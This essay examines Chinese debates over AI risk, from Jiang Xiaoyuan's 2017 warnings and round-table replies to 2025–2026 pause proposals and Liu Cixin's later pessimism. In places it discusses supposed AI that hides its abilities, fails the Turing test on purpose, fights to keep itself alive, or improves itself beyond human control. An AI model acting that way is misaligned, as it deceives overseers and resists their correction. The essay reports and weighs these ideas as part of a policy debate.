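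Jiang had earlier described AI with a Chinese saying about people who raise a tiger and suffer for it (养虎为患). He said people trust to luck and tell themselves that the tiger is still small and far from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the danger before deciding whether to raise a tiger. Wei replied that while risks are small or still controllable, researchers think more about the technical challenge and feasibility.

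This is probably an accurate description of researchers, and it concedes most of Jiang's complaint. A better argument for waiting, which Wei didn't make, is that people often learn a technology's dangers by building it. The British writer David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough to control it well, and by the time they do, control has become slow and expensive. Jiang's comparison of AI to a tiger cub leaves out this ignorance, because everybody knows what a tiger cub grows into, whereas people disagreed about what AI would become.

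A 2022 speech by Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, gives reason to doubt Wei's assumption that early risks stay manageable. In the speech, which Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached their own, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, not about robots rebelling.

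In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, take a position between Jiang's and Wei's. They argue that people should not do everything in AI that is technically possible. They propose an assessment before each decision, rules that change with the technology, and a review at every stage. These measures suit a situation in which nobody knows what AI will become, provided that the reviewers have the power to stop a project.

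### A limit at consciousness

Wei did accept that researchers might have to slow down once brain-inspired computing reached consciousness. He said it had moved from imitating human calculation to imitating reasoning and memory. Yu had mentioned that countries restrict cloning by law, and Wei called this a good example for AI. He took the idea of a limit at consciousness partly from films, including *A.I.*, in which a robot boy outlives his parents and sinks himself in the sea out of grief.

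Lin disagreed. He thought that conscious robots would be a very important direction for brain-inspired research and that countries would certainly put great resources into them. During the audience discussion, he said that conscious robots given the goal of keeping their own bodies alive would do everything they could to survive. He was explaining why this would differ from uploading a human mind and didn't present it as a danger, though Jiang could have.

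The two natural scientists disagreed about the only specific limit anyone had proposed for research, and Wei was closer to Jiang on this than to Lin. A law imposing that limit would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed test for consciousness, whereas inspectors can establish whether a laboratory has cloned an embryo. Wei himself doubted that the usual methods of science could explain consciousness.

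The limit may also be in the wrong place, since a machine without consciousness could still do great harm. Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", but Logogram thinks he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. Those are easier to test for than experience and closer to what Jiang feared. A limit based on them would make more sense than Wei's, though it would interfere with useful products much sooner, because companies want machines that can plan.

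### Jobs

Jiang asked whether the promised new jobs would be among the 90 per cent that AI could take over. The experts' claims don't quite contradict each other, because the 90 per cent presumably refers only to jobs that exist now. But technology that could do nine-tenths of today's jobs could probably do many of the new ones too. That inference was doubtful in 2017, when a program usually handled one task, but it is more plausible now that a single language model can handle many.

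Wei was more sceptical about the numbers. In his lecture he cited a forecast, which he attributed to Stephen Hawking, that machines would replace half of 750 occupations, including secretaries, taxi drivers and tour guides, within twenty years. He thought the forecast badly underestimated how complicated such jobs are, but accepted that machines were already replacing people on assembly lines. He also pointed out that many factories run short of workers during the Spring Festival, when migrant workers go home, and that factories around Wenzhou were eager to automate.

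Two days after the event, People's Daily interviewed Wang Feiyue and Yi Jianqiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, who were not responding to Jiang. Wang said that where AI was actually in use, workers had so far only changed roles, because people still had to monitor the AI, gather and analyse information, run trials and manage the process. Yi expected some impact on employment but thought that work would take new forms rather than disappear. Science and Technology Review quoted both in its 2017 article on polarized opinion. The article named Elon Musk and Hawking as steady opponents of AI but did not mention that Jiang had been making a similar case in China for two years.

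The Hangzhou solar panel factory offers some support to both sides. Its personnel manager said that the workers who remained had to master more processes, write programs and read data from the equipment, which is the change of role that Wang described. The manager also complained that they often missed faults. But roles can change for the workers who stay even when most workers lose their jobs, and the manager did not say what had become of the 220 or more people who no longer worked in that workshop.

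Jiang's advice to local governments was fairly moderate. He advised against robots that only cut costs, but governments could still consider ones that brought a new generation of production technology. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, since the Hangzhou robots both raised efficiency and reduced staff. A city that followed his advice would also face Lin's problem on a smaller scale, because its factories would have to compete with those in cities that didn't. Yuan would reply that the harm depends on the mode of production, but a city government can't change that.

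There is still little evidence from China to settle this. Xue said in July 2026 that AI's effects on society were only starting to appear, because society had not yet adopted it on a truly large scale. If so, neither Jiang's prediction of mass unemployment nor Yi's prediction that work would take new forms has been properly tested.

### Control and competition in 2025 and 2026

Prominent Chinese experts now sound much more like Jiang on loss of control than the scientists of 2017 did. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2025 that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than anticipated. He warned that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Xue called loss of control the most worrying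 kind of risk and said that humanity must keep ultimate control. He described AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers as "a stage that must be avoided".

Xue, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen all want AI to be controlled, but none has adopted Jiang's idea of stopping research at its source. When an interviewer asked Xue whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improving AI and left the question open. Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Logogram reports that he later preferred strengthening defenses to limiting AI's capabilities. Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate.

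In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) doubted that this could work. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and several generations of models might appear while diplomats negotiated. The analysis also noted that Anthropic had filed to go public three days before its appeal. The timing is a reason to question the company's motives, but a pause would be difficult to verify whatever they were.

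Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case again in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly, but that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers, and he asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that America wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiang had a point, because a country that suspects a slowdown is meant to keep it behind has little reason to join.

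Anthropic then tried slowing down by itself. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model act as its developers intend. No incident forced the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he still considered a full halt "infeasible and undesirable".

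This disproves the strongest version of Lin's argument, that competition leaves a developer no room. But the room is small if six weeks counts as very substantial. Writing for the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to convince China that America is serious.

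Amodei rejected that order of events in a post on 6 December. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low", but wrote that "we should try". Lin had made the same argument about America nine years earlier, but did not suggest trying.

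## Whether the warning is hostile to science

Chinese writers who criticize alarm about AI, or who criticize opponents of scientism, have often treated three different complaints as one. They say that the alarm is unscientific, that it is technophobic (more fearful than the evidence justifies), or that it belongs to a movement against science. These complaints differ because someone who doesn't fear technology can still give a warning based on poor evidence, and people can fear a technology without opposing science. The first complaint is the easiest to find in print, though its fullest version was not aimed at Jiang.

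### Junk science

In June 2015, two months after Liu Liyuan's article, William Wang (王威廉), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") whether the singularity was a scientific theory or junk science. He was answering Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicted that people would merge with machines in 2045 and live forever, and a blog post by Tim Urban that had spread on WeChat in translation. Urban had compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god and asked whether that god would be kind.

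Wang judged singularity theory by the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a theory as a well-supported explanation of something in nature, built from facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. He said singularity theory had no mathematical statement, no measure that anyone could check and no repeatable experiment. He added that mainstream AI researchers had never accepted it, and that it had produced no useful technology in the ten years since Kurzweil's book.

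Some of this counts against Jiang. He repeated forecasts of how soon superintelligence would follow strong AI without giving any data for them, and no test could detect the machines he described, which fail the Turing test on purpose. But a warning about a technology, like a warning that a new kind of dam may burst, is not a theory of nature. It needs good reasons. Jiang's reasons were that nobody had proved a limit on machines and nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. Wang's definition has no bearing on either reason, and Wang's own conclusion, that people had "no need at all" to worry, would not qualify as a scientific theory either.

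He based that conclusion on how badly AI worked in 2015. Speech recognition often failed with children, old people and strong accents, translation from Chinese into English was mediocre, and deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning or planning. Asked whether robots might outsmart or even destroy people within ten years, he pointed to a picture in which an error message had been used as the English translation. He was right that robots would not destroy civilisation by 2025, but the weaknesses he gave as reasons not to worry have mostly gone.

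Much of the article is about Kurzweil, who by his own account took 250 pills a day to live until the singularity and who sold longevity supplements. Wang also borrowed a list from the American broadcaster CBS of ways people sell junk science, including playing on fear and using low-quality material from science fiction. A reader could apply both to Jiang, who used the films *Lucy* and *Eagle Eye*. But these are methods of persuasion, and a frightening claim illustrated with a film may still be true.

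Calling the warning science fiction also discredits it less than it might seem to. Wang traced the technological singularity to the novelist Vernor Vinge, but Vinge was also a mathematician who taught computer science. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Wang did not dismiss every concern about AI. He cited research on privacy, law, security and the economy, and a hundred-year study of AI's effects that Eric Horvitz had started at Stanford.

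### Fear and pessimism

At the 2017 round table, Jiang accepted the label of technology pessimist without argument. He thought the harmful edge of science's "double-edged sword" was outgrowing the other. This is a forecast about where technology is heading, and it would be technophobia only if the fear went well beyond the evidence. Jiang's practical advice was milder than a phobia would suggest. He accepted military AI as unavoidable and was open to industrial robots that improved production methods.

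The neuroscientist Lin Longnian came closest to accusing Jiang of hostility to science. He told Jiang that fearing science's dangers would not help the nation survive, and that human society would not stop developing because people were afraid of it. He was arguing that fear is useless, not that it is exaggerated, which would have been hard to reconcile with the even odds he had given humanity against AI. But fear is not always useless, since worry about cloning changed what researchers were allowed to do.

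Xu Yingjin did complain of needless panic, but he blamed films for it, and he thought they caused needless hopes as well.

### The charge of being anti-science

A limited search under Jiang's name found no text that calls him anti-science or technophobic, either for his views on AI or for his earlier writing, though one may exist. It also found no defence of his AI warning by Liu Bing, Liu Huajie or Tian Song, who share his criticism of scientism. The charge exists in a general form that is older than the debate on AI.

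In *“沉不下去的橡皮鸭”与科普工作者重任*, Sun Qian (2013), who worked at the China Association for Science and Technology, described superstition as an "unsinkable rubber duck" that always comes back up. Her history begins in 1999, when the government banned Falun Gong and scholars campaigned against the qigong masters and claims of paranormal powers that had flourished for two decades. In her account, a new challenge came between 2002 and 2006, starting with scholars who opposed "scientism" because of pollution, nuclear weapons and the treatment of people as machines. She wrote that later came people who cursed science as a tumour on society, and that others wanted to remove the word "pseudoscience" from the law on popularising science.

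Sun therefore accuses the critics of weakening respect for science, whatever they intended. She quotes an unnamed expert who asked whether a public that heard "anti-scientism" without a clear definition might lose its respect for science, and whether the idea might then serve some new cult. People who had watched educated officials endorse qigong masters had reason for this fear, which explains some of the intensity of the dispute that Xiao Xianjing had surveyed in 2002.

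But her argument groups together people who wanted different things. People who defend a faith healer say that scientists are wrong about what works, while Jiang's warning assumes that the scientists may succeed. He would have no reason to fear AI research if he thought its methods were empty, and he had more confidence in the engineers than Wei Hui did. Sun herself called it worthwhile to discuss how science affects society, and she praised a 2004 essay in which Gong Yuzhi called for science and the humanities to join. Jiang's case against AI would not exclude him from that discussion, though some of what he said about truth might.

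### Whether only users do harm

Sun and Lin both hold that science is neutral, meaning that it is neither good nor bad and only its users do harm. Sun wrote that science only discovers how the world works, so the cause of any damage should be traced to people. Lin told the round table that the harm "undoubtedly" comes from those who use science, not from scientists.

Liu Huajie attacked this view directly in a 2010 essay, though it mentions neither Jiang nor AI. He was answering Zhang Kaixun, a writer on science popularisation, who had called science and technology a tool with no values or responsibility of its own. Liu replied that the ideas behind the atomic bomb were aimed at killing, or threatening to kill, from the start, and that nobody designed the AK-47 for playing computer games. If only users were to blame, he argued, drugs would be purely the addict's problem, yet the law controls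 their production and even bans growing poppies. He also argued that Zhang contradicted himself by crediting science with human value while denying that it had any.

Liu is convincing about weapons, where the purpose is part of the design, but less so about basic research, because the physicists who discovered nuclear fission were not trying to make a bomb. His other argument is more useful for AI. He said that people now produce knowledge faster than they can understand or control it, and compared the result to a baby sitting among pebbles, razor blades, sulphuric acid and a nuclear button. The baby means no harm, and Jiang fears a similar case, in which a machine escapes control and does damage that none of its users wanted. Blaming the users doesn't help much in that case, and the people who could have prevented the damage are mostly the ones who built the machine.

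Yu Hai, the sociologist who chaired the round table, reached a similar position through Marx's theory of alienation, in which what workers make becomes a foreign power over them. Yu applied this to science, arguing that people create it and it can then harm them. He held as a principle that humanity must go on existing, citing the line in the Book of Changes that the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life. He asked the scientists whether, when a technology might break an ethical limit, they would consider the consequences or still put scientific truth above everything.

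He was a partial ally, however. In the audience discussion he said that Harari's prediction of inorganic beings replacing people made sense only if the machines were conscious, which he doubted they would be. They might learn people's preferences, but they would not understand why anyone loves *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He thought algorithms could manage most people, because most behaviour is routine, but never the few who write the algorithms' rules. He conceded that nobody yet knew whether engineers might give machines a heart.

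Yu's own theory undermines his reassurance. For Marx, capital dominates the workers who produce it, even though it has no mind. If he is right, a machine could also dominate people without understanding *Hamlet*. The few people who write the rules offer little protection if everyone else already follows the algorithm.

Yu did not oppose science. He wanted AI to advance together with other disciplines, within the limits of existing law, politics and culture, and he ended by asking people to embrace AI with both scientific exploration and ethics.

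### Hawking and the limits of experiment

A member of the audience asked why scientists and philosophers seemed to mean different things by truth. Lin answered that philosophy began when people were too poor to do more than think. Its results are hard to judge, he said, so they depend on how many people believe them. An experiment gives the same result everywhere, and once people can test something, they can only accept the result. In his account, mathematics separated from philosophy first, followed by physics, chemistry, biology and psychology, and philosophy gradually shrinks as science expands.

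Jiang said the opposite had happened with Stephen Hawking, who late in life gave many fields back to the philosophers. In making this point, Jiang brought up the many pictures of the world in *The Grand Design* and added that all of them are equally legitimate in philosophy.

This doesn't answer Lin's point, and it overstates Hawking's. Hawking and his co-author Leonard Mlodinow held that nobody can call one model more real than another when both agree with observation. Their view still rules out models that disagree with observation, which is close to what Lin was saying. Jiang's version also weakens his own case, because if all pictures are equally legitimate, so is the one in which AI stays harmless, and so are those of the qigong masters who worried Sun. He agreed with Lin that speculation is neither true nor false, but his warning has to be a claim that can be true.

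Jiang had given a much better answer ten years earlier, in a 2007 dialogue with Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*. A Russian collection of Liu's essays includes it under the title "Why are people worth saving? Liu Cixin versus Jiang Xiaoyuan". They discussed technology in general. Liu said he firmly believed that technology could solve every problem, and Jiang replied that this made him a believer in scientism. Liu then asked him to imagine that only the two of them and the woman moderating were left alive, carrying the whole of civilisation, and that the men could survive only by eating her. Jiang refused. Liu objected that Shakespeare, Einstein and Goethe would vanish because of him. Jiang answered that science could not settle whether to eat her, and that by doing it they would throw away their humanity.

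That reply does point to a limit of Lin's rule, since no experiment can show what is worth preserving or how large a risk people should take for knowledge. But experiments and experience can show a good deal about how large the risk is, and on that question Lin was right that speculation should give way to them.

### Liu Cixin in 2026

Liu kept his faith in technology for a long time. In a talk at NYU Shanghai, he rejected forbidden zones in science and saw the greater risk in holding it back, the Shanghai news site SHINE reported in *Sci-fi author speaks of our shared destiny*. In 2024 he told Global Times that he was firmly optimistic about humanity's future.

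Liu was much gloomier at a forum on 28 March 2026, which Science Writing Review (2026) printed as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The pull of reality and the limits of imagination"). He said people would first hand AI repetitive work, then more important decisions, and finally most of the running of society, which he called a road of no return. The AI might give the power back if people asked, but by then they might not want it and would no longer know how to use it. Liu's account is easier to believe than Jiang's fear of machines that hide their strength and rebel, because it doesn't require a rebellion.

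Jiang and Liu now nearly agree about merging with machines. Jiang had called it a gentle way of being eliminated. When Mi Lei, the investor who moderated, proposed a fusion of "carbon and silicon" as humanity's way forward, Liu said this might be something people tell themselves for comfort. He compared AI to an express train that would pass people in an instant and keep pulling away, so adding a little human intelligence to it afterwards would hardly matter.

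Others on the stage were less worried. Zhang Shuangnan, an astrophysicist, did not think AI would really threaten people, and trusted people to solve its problems once they recognised them. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, expected people to lose control of their software, yet thought civilisation might decline without AI's help in basic science. He also said that the engineers building AI undervalued people trained in the humanities and social sciences, and needed their help to judge whether civilisation was ready. Yu and Jiang had made the same argument to engineers in 2017.

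Liu did not ask anyone to stop. He thought the only good choice was to adapt, perhaps by giving up the principle that those who do not work shall not eat, and he still believed that a future without interstellar travel would be dim. He also still disagreed with Jiang's view of science. He told the forum that science fiction made him feel rather inferior beside science, and that the ideas readers admire as imaginative are mostly ones scientists were playing with a hundred years ago.
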